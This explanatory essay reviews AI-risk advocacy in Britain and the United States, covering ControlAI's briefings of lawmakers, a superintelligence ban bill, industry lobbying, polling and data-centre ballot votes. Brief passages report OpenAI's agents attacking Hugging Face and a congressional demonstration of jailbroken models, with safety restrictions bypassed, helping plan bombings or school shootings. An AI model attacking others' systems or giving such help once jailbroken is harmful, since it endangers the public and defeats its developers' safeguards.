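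To show that voters care, she cites a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87 per cent of people in the UK supported requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. She also brings recent newspaper articles about AI, and politicians often ask, "Can I keep them?" Some may never read the articles, but a briefing can show policymakers articles they would never have come across.

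Finally, García Martínez asks the politician to support ControlAI's campaign in public and to suggest a colleague who might want a briefing.

### What the politicians knew

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but seldom had time to learn about the risks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. So a 45-minute briefing may be the most time anyone in the office has spent on the subject.

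Many of the objections came from everyday experience. One staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A politician assumed a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others thought governments had failed to control social media and would do no better with AI. Unlike the writer of an article, someone giving a briefing in person can ask which of these beliefs a policymaker holds.

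García Martínez continued the briefings and wrote a second account of them. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes a politician who stopped her halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The politician could have gone home very aware of the problem and still not known what to do, which is Kingdon's point about the policy stream. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

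She also quotes an American advocate, who posts as Mass_Driver, on meetings in Washington. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a local office asked for something to help explain what a data centre was. These are anecdotes, but they fit what García Martínez found in Britain.

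### How many politicians signed

ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a short, three-paragraph statement. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that specialised AI is useful but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

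Staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 politicians had signed a statement that contained it. The wording may have helped, because signatories only have to accept that experts have warned of extinction, not predict it themselves. A Labour MP could also sign just to remind the government of its own promise. Politicians who sign do take a public position, but a milder one than supporting a ban on superintelligence, which the statement doesn't mention.

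ControlAI (2026) published later counts, which covered its results up to January 2026, and updated some of them in March. In May, two outside supporters published an assessment that used ControlAI's data, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza). The latest figure comes from a magazine column, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026).

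| Date | People or meetings | UK supporters | Share who signed after a briefing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 politicians | Not given | 1 in 3 | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings by one adviser | Over 100 | Not given | García Martínez |
| March 2026 | 279 politicians in all countries | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 | ControlAI |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 UK meetings | 125 | 48.5% | lgonza |
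| 30 July 2026 | Not given | Over 125 | Not given | Ahmed |

One in two politicians signed after ControlAI briefed them, but it has not briefed most politicians. Of the 125 supporters in May, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons.

The share who signed rose from a third to a half, perhaps because García Martínez and her colleagues got better at explaining the problem. They also had more supporters' names to show, and García Martínez says an early supporter took a bigger risk than the hundredth. Supporters also introduced their own colleagues, probably ones they thought would be interested, so the later politicians may have been easier to convince. Some people briefed in early 2025 may also have signed later.

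Some supporters signed for reasons other than a briefing. If 48.5 per cent of about 160 people signed after one, that accounts for about 78 of the 125 supporters, and the other 47 or so signed without a meeting or before it began. This calculation is rough because ControlAI counts meetings, and some may have been repeat visits. The assessment attributes about five to ten supporters to emails from constituents. The others may have followed a colleague's example or already agreed.

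García Martínez believes that the campaign began to spread by itself once it had 40 to 50 supporters. The counts are partly consistent with this. If a third of the first 70 politicians signed, ControlAI had roughly 25 supporters in May 2025 and gained about 11 a month until it passed 100 around December. It then gained about five a month until May 2026. Support seems to have spread quickly and then slowed, perhaps because ControlAI had already reached the most willing politicians.

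These numbers come from ControlAI and people close to it, and without a comparison group it's unclear how many politicians would have signed anyway, especially among those willing to accept a meeting. García Martínez herself names two other causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress. ControlAI could easily learn more by contacting politicians in random order, since it can't contact them all at once. It could then check whether those it approached first were more likely to speak about superintelligence in the following months than those still waiting.

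### Is this fast for a campaign?

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for the speed of recruiting politicians. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

How quickly ControlAI has recruited supporters compared with other campaigns depends on whom one counts. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. ControlAI recruited 125 supporters in 16 months, about twice Zero Hour's rate. But both campaigns recruited about 35 MPs a year, so ControlAI's lead comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who have much less power than MPs over a national AI law. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on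 leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in its first year.

In ControlAI's favour, it started with no contacts in Parliament and about three people working on a subject that most politicians had never considered, unlike climate change or the European Union. The two authors also argue that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That claim goes well beyond their evidence, because they don't estimate what a signature costs or how much it reduces the risk.

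Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is a better standard for what signatures can lead to. It got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion and about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began.

### What supporters did next

In January 2026 the House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates, one about an international moratorium. In a debate on 8 January, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, stop anyone in the UK from building it and seek an international ban. ControlAI would count this as a success. But the peer also said they had first spoken about the subject in their twenties and had been interested in it all their life. ControlAI's campaign therefore can't be the source of their concern, though it may have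 given them an occasion to speak.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, went further in March. He proposed a new clause, which ControlAI helped to draft, for a government bill on cyber security. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 MPs as co-sponsors, one an independent and the rest from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. New Clause 12 would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment for a shutdown and practise using it. Ministers would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

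On 16 June the Commons debated New Clause 12 together with more than a dozen other proposals, as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. Sobel had got the clause onto the policy agenda, but MPs then voted on only three of the proposals, and New Clause 12 was not one of them. They rejected all three and passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

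The clause Sobel proposed is still some of the best evidence that ControlAI has influenced anything beyond a list of names. Sobel proposed it four months before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the proposal.

The attack is a more serious rival explanation for what happened in September. On the 8th, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence in the UK. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system that could seriously damage the country's security by neutralising or getting around the human authorities. The bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict the resources that someone could use to build such a system.

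Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to seek a global treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service signed the letter. The letter asks for much more than the campaign statement did, but its signatories were not many fewer than the 93 Westminster supporters ControlAI had in May.

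The government refused to back the bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it was considering narrower measures on national security. These could be a real concession or a polite refusal. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that few such bills become law, because backbenchers get so little parliamentary time.

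Politicians who support ControlAI may also have different aims. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a security threat and investing heavily in Britain's own AI. She worried that the country was being left behind. Concerns about competition could crowd out concerns about extinction in a coalition like this one.

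ControlAI has also influenced the agenda elsewhere. It says that its work in Canada, where it has one member of staff, led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, at which its founder, Andrea Miotti, gave evidence. In the United States it claims to have given more than 100 briefings to "members of Congress and staff", but only 18 of the people it had briefed by May 2026 were members. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, a report by the Turkish news site Mynet, says that ControlAI also advised on the ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced. The report adds that neither the American nor the British bill is likely to pass.

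### Staff meetings, panels and experts in the office

Other advocates have concentrated on staff. Akash Wasil, who posts online as Orpheus16, held dozens of meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers in 2023 and wrote about them afterwards. García Martínez recommends his account to people who want to do the same in the United States, though she warns that the politics have changed a lot since then. She tries out new arguments on staffers first because they ask more questions than politicians and are more candid about what they didn't understand.

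The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, organised panels for congressional staff. Its *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (2024) describes one about President Biden's executive order on AI. Four speakers from different organisations discussed what the order covered and what Congress should add, including controls on models that could help someone build new weapons. Staff at a panel can hear experts disagree without having to take a side, but the organiser has less control over the subject and no obvious moment to ask for a commitment. The group's later panels covered education, music and cyber security, which may have attracted more staff but were further from catastrophic risk.

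An expert can also join a legislator's office. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked at NASA, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI from 2023 to 2024 through a fellowship for scientists. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) says that she analysed bills, met companies and constituents, trained the office's staff and proposed new laws. Kelly chose among her ideas, and in July 2024 he and a Republican senator introduced one as a bill. It would have created a national campaign to teach consumers about AI.

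Like the caucus staffer in Zelizer's experiments, Wagstaff worked for the office, so it had reason to trust her. But a fellow works on what the legislator considers important, which for Kelly included consumers' understanding of AI. Serena Booth, a fellow in the same group, later gave a talk on her time in the Senate. *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* (Booth, 2025) dealt with consumer protection and financial services. Someone who wants Congress to discuss extinction may therefore find a fellowship frustrating. Offices certainly want the help, though. Wagstaff counts about 90 openings for 36 congressional fellows.

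### Showing lawmakers what a model can do

García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip convinces people more than any polished pitch. In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a more alarming demonstration of how jailbroken AI models, whose safety restrictions had been bypassed, could help a person commit a bombing or a school shooting. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, found it "very scary" that a few typed questions had been enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, called Congress "light years behind".

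These are strong reactions from a party whose leaders mostly oppose new rules. A demonstration avoids the problem of the chicken recipes, because nobody has to imagine what the model might do. But the members had seen a model help a dangerous person, so they talked about dangerous people. Pfluger wanted guardrails to keep children safe. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in a committee room, and members who have just seen a model misused may not start to worry about losing control of one.

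At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable that same month, lawmakers' attention quickly scattered across different AI issues, according to a news article reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to pay for safety research. Other members raised deepfake pornography, energy use, the war with Iran and military AI that might refuse to kill, and the chairman asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

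### How much access the industry has

The MPs García Martínez met said technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and some found it refreshing to hear about the risks. Ministers hear from companies even more. lgonza and the co-author searched British government records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 and found 530 ministerial meetings related to AI. At the technology department, industry was represented about nine times as often as everyone else. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers across all departments.

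Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the authors say these figures do not prove undue influence. ControlAI had also chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. But ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so one minister can do more to help or hinder a bill than dozens of people on ControlAI's list.

Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 US federal lobbyists between them in 2024, according to figures that García Martínez quotes from Mass_Driver. ControlAI had the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time person briefing Congress in 2025 and 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Amazon's 126 lobbyists also work on taxes, deliveries and other issues. OpenAI had only 18, but that is still enough to follow every AI bill in Congress, which a group with one lobbyist can't do.

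The companies also brief policymakers on risks. In the week after the jailbreaking demonstration was in the news, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Homeland Security Committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and one with the White House. Outside groups can't match these briefings, because only the company knows what its unreleased model can do. Committee staff may well come away more worried about AI, but they have learned about the danger from the people with the most to lose from strict rules, who can suggest a remedy in the same meeting.

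Lobbyists sometimes prefer shaping a law to stopping it. In May 2026 the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for a bill that would make large AI developers hire outside auditors and report catastrophic risks. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators modelled it on laws in New York and California, partly "at the urging of industry lobbyists" who wanted the states to converge on one standard. People who worry about AI risk also got some of what they wanted, but the industry's help is a reason to check how demanding the audits are.

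### Election money

Companies and investors can also spend money on elections. García Martínez cites a *New York Times* report that Silicon Valley was putting up to $200 million into two new super PACs before the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The donors aimed to unseat politicians they considered too unfriendly to AI development, a strategy the cryptocurrency industry had used before.

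The better known of the two is Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for leading AI developers, and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

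A single primary is a poor test of what this money can do, because Bores had several well-known rivals and voters had many reasons unrelated to AI to choose among them. The spending may also affect legislators who never become targets. If a senator's staff have seen millions of dollars go into adverts against one sponsor of an AI law, they may advise against sponsoring another, and no election result would show this. An advocacy group's briefing can explain the risk of superintelligence to that senator but can't protect them from the adverts.

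### Raising an issue and blocking a bill

ControlAI and the AI industry appear to have different kinds of influence in Britain. The industry has access to ministers, while ControlAI's small team got superintelligence into debates, an amendment and a bill by explaining the issue well and being patient. To get a ban passed, ControlAI would also have to win over ministers, party leaders and a majority in both houses, which gives opponents the same kind of advantage that Butler and Miller found in American states.

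This doesn't prove that the industry blocked Sobel's proposals. Ministers wanted economic growth from AI anyway, and most backbenchers' bills fail even when nobody lobbies against them. The evidence would be stronger if a minister had supported New Clause 12 until a company objected, or if party leaders had met lobbyists and then refused to schedule a bill that had clear majority support.

The imbalance can also help people who worry about AI risk when they are defending something. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many technology companies had wanted the moratorium. Opponents didn't have to agree on what AI laws should contain, only that states should be free to pass them. Wagstaff notes that in December President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to challenge state AI laws that conflicted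 with his policy of "global AI dominance". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the federal government would have to win in court or persuade Congress to change its mind.

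## Public opinion, constituents' messages and mass outreach

García Martínez takes a poll to her briefings because politicians want to know what voters think. ControlAI also asks members of the public to write to their representatives, while other groups make videos or hold protests. All of this depends on public concern about AI reaching lawmakers and changing what they do. People have to care about the subject, and their representative has to find out and think their concern matters enough to act on. A poll can show that people are worried without showing that their representative knows or will act.

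### What American voters said in 2026

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people in its exit polls for the November midterms thought AI did more harm than good. In an April survey of 1,221 American adults by Chapman University, about half feared that AI would harm politics, and about half that it would harm the economy. According to Gazzetta.gr's Greek news report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, AI was among Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, but this was also the first year Chapman asked specifically about AI, so the ranking can't show that people had become more afraid of it.

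Gallup has better evidence of a trend. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) found that the share of workers worried about technology making their job obsolete had risen by seven percentage points in a year.

These polls named a danger and asked people about it. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to weigh the danger against other issues, or let them answer in their own words. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports which issue midterm voters considered the most important. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* describes an open question from the Pew Research Center in which government ethics came second, after the economy, with only 9 per cent of voters, so AI can't have had more than 9 per cent.

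| What the pollster asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Name an issue in your own words | 9% or less named AI | UA.News |
| Which issue is the most important? | About 40% the economy, 30% the state of democracy, so about 30% for everything else | PBS News |
| Were AI data centres a factor in your vote? | Over half called them a major factor | CBS News |
| Are you afraid that AI will harm politics? | 51.9% afraid or very afraid | Gazzetta.gr |
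| Do you worry that technology could make your job obsolete? | 27% of workers | Saad |

These results are compatible because a voter can call many things a major factor. According to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), more than half of voters called government corruption "crucial" to their vote, and nearly as many said the same of the cost of living. An advocate could truthfully tell a senator that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but the senator's pollster could point out that fewer than one in ten brought up AI themselves.

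Open-ended questions can also understate concern about AI, because someone who answers "the economy" may be thinking of a job that AI could take. UA.News describes a September poll by Emerson College in which AI regulation ranked just behind immigration and petrol prices. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that the economy was the top issue for supporters of both parties. AI was probably a second-rank issue that autumn, well below the economy.

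None of these figures separates concern about catastrophic risk from other worries about AI. People who fear for their jobs or electricity bills are counted together with those who fear human extinction, so even the 9 per cent is an upper limit on the share of voters whose top concern is extinction from AI.

The public's top concerns can change quickly, though. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was their top concern. By August 2026 fewer than 1 per cent did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

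### How wording and sponsors affect the answer

Polls on data centres differ enough that a campaigner can choose a convenient number. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one locally, and 48 per cent of all Americans were strongly opposed. Pew asked whether people would be comfortable with a new data centre in their area, and six in ten said no, as FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports. The highest figure, 75 per cent, comes from the news site Heatmap. A poll in Ohio, which has more than 250 data centres, found 55 per cent opposed. The polls also differed in date and sample, so differences in wording explain only part of the gap.

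Wording probably matters more for superintelligence, because few people have a settled opinion about it. Hardly anyone would say no to the question in ControlAI's British poll about making developers prove safety before release, because it mentions a benefit and leaves out the drawbacks. Support would probably be lower if the question added that new medicines might be delayed or that China might continue development anyway.

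A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. People who want a permanent ban and people who would accept the technology under those conditions might disagree about an actual bill.

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for the policies that their polls found to be popular. Professional pollsters collected the answers, so the sponsors' campaigning doesn't make the results false, but the sponsor chooses the question and decides whether to publish the results.

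Two surveys from the spring of 2023 show how much poll results on AI risk can depend on the question. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found in one that 59 per cent of American adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the other, it asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, and about 4 per cent chose AI, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war. The surveys are old, but the choice of question still matters. Advocates could make their polls more convincing by giving half the respondents a version that states the main objection and publishing both results.

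### Whether politicians follow the public's attention

In 2019 Pablo Barberá and colleagues published a study of tweets by members of Congress and the public in 2013 and 2014. They sorted the tweets into topics and checked whose attention to each topic shifted first. They concluded that legislators were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, and that they responded more to their own supporters than to the general public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, describes the same study more pessimistically. He says the general public did not lead Congress across the 100 topics, while more attentive groups, including partisans, had a modest influence. Both accounts imply that a legislator will notice supporters' worries sooner than opponents'.

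Schiff applied similar methods to AI. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and used keywords to identify those about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. When the number of public tweets in a week rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized fluctuation), members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI that week, an increase of 22 per cent on their weekly average of 6.7.

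The increase was 20 per cent for tweets about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for competition, but the last two could be due to chance.

Schiff's estimates are too imprecise to support his conclusion that the public leads Congress on AI's economic side but not on its ethics. The effect was 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics, a difference of 0.2. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.5, calculated from the published significance levels and assuming the two estimates are independent. The public may have had nearly as much influence on ethics as on innovation, and Schiff acknowledges that it could have some influence on ethics.

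He also warns against reading his results as cause and effect. A news story could have made both the public and Congress tweet about AI in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI also aren't typical voters. About 19 per cent of their tweets were about innovation and 5 per cent about ethics. In Congress, the share of AI tweets that were about ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years. Since public interest in ethics barely grew, somebody other than the Twitter public probably put it on the agenda. This gives people worried about AI risk a reason to keep working with experts and staff as well as voters.

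State legislators have more varied influences. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, draws on 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 by state and national politicians, media outlets and members of the public. The researchers found that state legislators responded consistently to people in their state, above all to partisans who follow state politics closely. Members of Congress also had a strong influence, and local media a moderate one. Presidents and national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial influence that the researchers could find.

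If this applies to AI, an article in a state newspaper could reach a state legislator better than a segment on national television. But the summary gives no effect sizes, and tweeting is one of the easiest things a politician can do about an issue. In Schiff's study, a typical rise in public attention produced one or two extra tweets a week from all of Congress combined.

### Telling legislators what their district thinks

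Legislators who care about voters' opinions can still misjudge them. In an experiment published in 2011, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether better information about those opinions changes how legislators vote. They surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico before the state legislature voted on a tax rebate, then sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 members of the lower house the results for their own districts. The members who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their district. The difference came mainly from districts where support was relatively weak, perhaps because legislators tend to assume that everyone likes a rebate.

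Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later had much less success. They invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online summary of their districts' opinions on several policies, and only 11 per cent did. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

The two experiments differed in many ways, but timing seems a likely explanation. The New Mexico survey was about a vote the legislators had coming up. Kalla and Porter offered general information that legislators had no immediate use for. A national poll on superintelligence is more like Kalla and Porter's information, while a district poll on a particular AI bill, delivered just before the committee votes, would be closer to the New Mexico survey. District polls cost much more per legislator, so they make sense mainly for the few who could decide whether a bill passes.

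### Emails and calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan ran one of the first field experiments on constituents' messages, in New Hampshire. Groups that wanted smoke-free workplaces asked their supporters to email legislators, and Bergan chose at random which legislators would receive the emails. His 2009 article reports that the emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points. In 2015, Bergan and Richard Cole reported a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls about an anti-bullying bill made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

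Both estimates are larger than the 5 points that Zelizer found for private briefings, and both concern actual votes, which matter more than cosponsorship. They are also imprecise, because state legislatures have so few members (Michigan's has 148). The bills were easy to support, because everybody understands smoking and bullying, the proposals already existed, and voting for them upset few people. An email asking for a ban on superintelligence is about something most recipients have never thought about, and often there is no bill for them to vote on. Members of Congress also receive far more messages than state legislators do, so each message probably has less influence.

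Neither experiment compared form messages with personal ones, so there is no good estimate of the difference. In several surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, staff said that individual messages do more than identical ones to sway an undecided member. Staff may not know what sways their boss, but their answer is plausible because writing a letter takes effort and so shows that the writer cares about the issue, while pressing a button shows only that they agree. An office can still count form messages for and against a bill. Supporters who use a form could add two or three sentences about their own job or town, which takes little effort and shows the office that a person wrote to it.

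The sender of a message also matters. In a 2016 study, Butler and Adam Dynes found that politicians discount the opinions of constituents who disagree with them, for example by assuming those constituents know less about the subject. A Republican senator may therefore take a letter about AI more seriously from a Republican small-business owner than from a Democratic student.

People have used ControlAI's online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to their representatives. If these had been divided equally among the 650 British MPs and 535 members of Congress, each would have received about 135. That is enough for an office to notice, especially if the messages arrive together.

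Nobody has separated the effect of these messages from the effects of ControlAI's briefings to politicians and of AI being in the news. The closest thing to an estimate is lgonza's assessment, which attributes five to ten of ControlAI's 125 British supporters to constituents' emails. Even if only a tenth of the messages went to British politicians, that would be one supporter for every 1,600 to 3,200 messages. This may understate the effect, because some messages may have led a politician to accept a briefing and then sign. It may also overstate the effect, since some of the five to ten might have signed anyway.

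ControlAI could find out by choosing half of all constituencies at random and asking supporters there to write a month before everyone else. It could then compare how many politicians in each half agreed to a briefing during that month. Supporters in the other half would lose very little by waiting.

### Videos about AI risk

Online videos reach people who would never read an op-ed. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated how much useful viewing various AI-safety channels produced for each dollar they cost. A view can mean three seconds or an hour, so they counted minutes watched and then adjusted them:

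quality-adjusted viewer minutes = minutes watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Audience quality is higher if the viewers have influence over AI. Fidelity measures how well the video gets its message across, and alignment measures how close that message is to what Abramovitch and Chen think people should hear about AI safety. Dividing the result by the channel's costs, including the creator's time, gives a figure per dollar.

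The weights are judgements, and they can decide the ranking. Take two invented channels that each cost $10,000. The first has a million minutes of viewing by the general public and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 25 adjusted minutes per dollar. The second has only 50,000 minutes, with weights of 4, 1 and 1, which gives 20. If someone gives its audience of policy staff a weight of 10 instead of 4, the second channel scores 50, twice as much as the first. Chen also co-founded Manifund, a platform that funds AI-safety projects, so he has a stake in the field, though readers can put in their own weights.

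A more basic problem is that minutes watched don't show whether viewers changed their minds, let alone whether policy changed. Researchers have tested the effects of op-eds much more thoroughly than those of these videos. They could test a video by showing it to a random half of a survey sample and asking both halves about AI a month later.

One advantage of videos for lobbying is that a creator can ask viewers to contact their representative through a link and count how many follow it. A funder could then compare channels by messages sent, a closer measure of influence than viewing time, although most of the doubts about form messages would still apply.

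### What protests can do

The effects of protests are hard to measure because people protest about issues that are already gaining support. Andreas Madestam and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with otherwise similar places that stayed dry. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending. Fewer people came where it rained, and the rain had nothing to do with local politics. In the dry places, Republicans won more votes at the 2010 midterm elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester brought in more than one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who hadn't attended.

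Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the American civil rights movement suggests that protesters' tactics matter a great deal. Counties near non-violent protests shifted towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in presidential elections. Violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent in 1968. Non-violent protest also led the news media to cover civil rights more and Congress to pay more attention to the issue, while violence shifted attention towards law and order.

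The best evidence that protest can affect both the agenda and votes comes from the Tea Party and the civil rights movement, but it may have little relevance to AI. Those movements brought out huge numbers of people, many of whom already had strong grievances, while the first protests about AI risk drew dozens. The Tea Party also worked through a major party that wanted its supporters' votes. A small protest outside an AI company's office might still get a local news story, which state legislators may notice.

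Some campaigners hope that radical demands will make moderate ones look reasonable. Brent Simpson and colleagues tested this in online experiments about animal rights and climate activism, published in 2022. When one group used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, but a radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. A demand to ban superintelligence therefore may not make an auditing law look moderate. Using vandalism to produce the effect would be wrong and, given Wasow's results, probably unwise.

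### What voters worry about instead

Advocates who make the public worry about AI can't choose what people worry about. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other counts differ slightly. Only Harwood, a North Dakota town with fewer than a thousand residents, sided with the industry. The votes took place in individual communities, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says the ten states voted to ban data centres. The article's early count found at least six bans, and many of the other measures only restrict sites that use more than 25 megawatts or pause approvals for periods such as 180 days.

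The campaigns were mostly about local issues that have little to do with losing control of AI. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that "utility bills, data centers" came up almost every time he asked people about their problems. The same article connects the votes to a long struggle over who has to live with pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns.

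A politician can satisfy most of these voters without making AI any safer. If a company builds its own power station, pays for its grid connection and plants trees around the site, the neighbours' bills may stop rising while the company trains the same model. National Law Review's advice to developers includes several such steps. The White House had already responded similarly by asking companies and utilities to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" on electricity costs.

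The votes may still help people who worry about catastrophe. Training advanced AI requires computing power, so slower construction could give governments more time. The effect is probably small, though, because a developer who loses in one town can build in another, and National Law Review says demand remains strong. CBS News found that voters who thought AI was harmful were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, so opposition isn't purely about electricity.

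Some politicians have tried to connect the two. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. In Kingdon's terms, she used a change in the politics stream to promote a solution to a different problem from the one most voters had in mind. This could work, because legislators often combine issues. But if her colleagues think voters only wanted lower bills, they have no electoral reason to follow her. Advocates who present the ballot measures as votes against superintelligence would be misleading lawmakers, who can easily check.

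### When mobilisation makes AI partisan

Politicians respond most to their own supporters, so mobilising one party's voters is often the quickest way to gain influence, but it can also turn the other party against the issue. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" in an advert and won a Senate seat. The advert may have helped Brown, but it gave Republicans a reason to see restrictions on AI as a Democratic cause.

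Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of those who answered, 65 per cent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between parties. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

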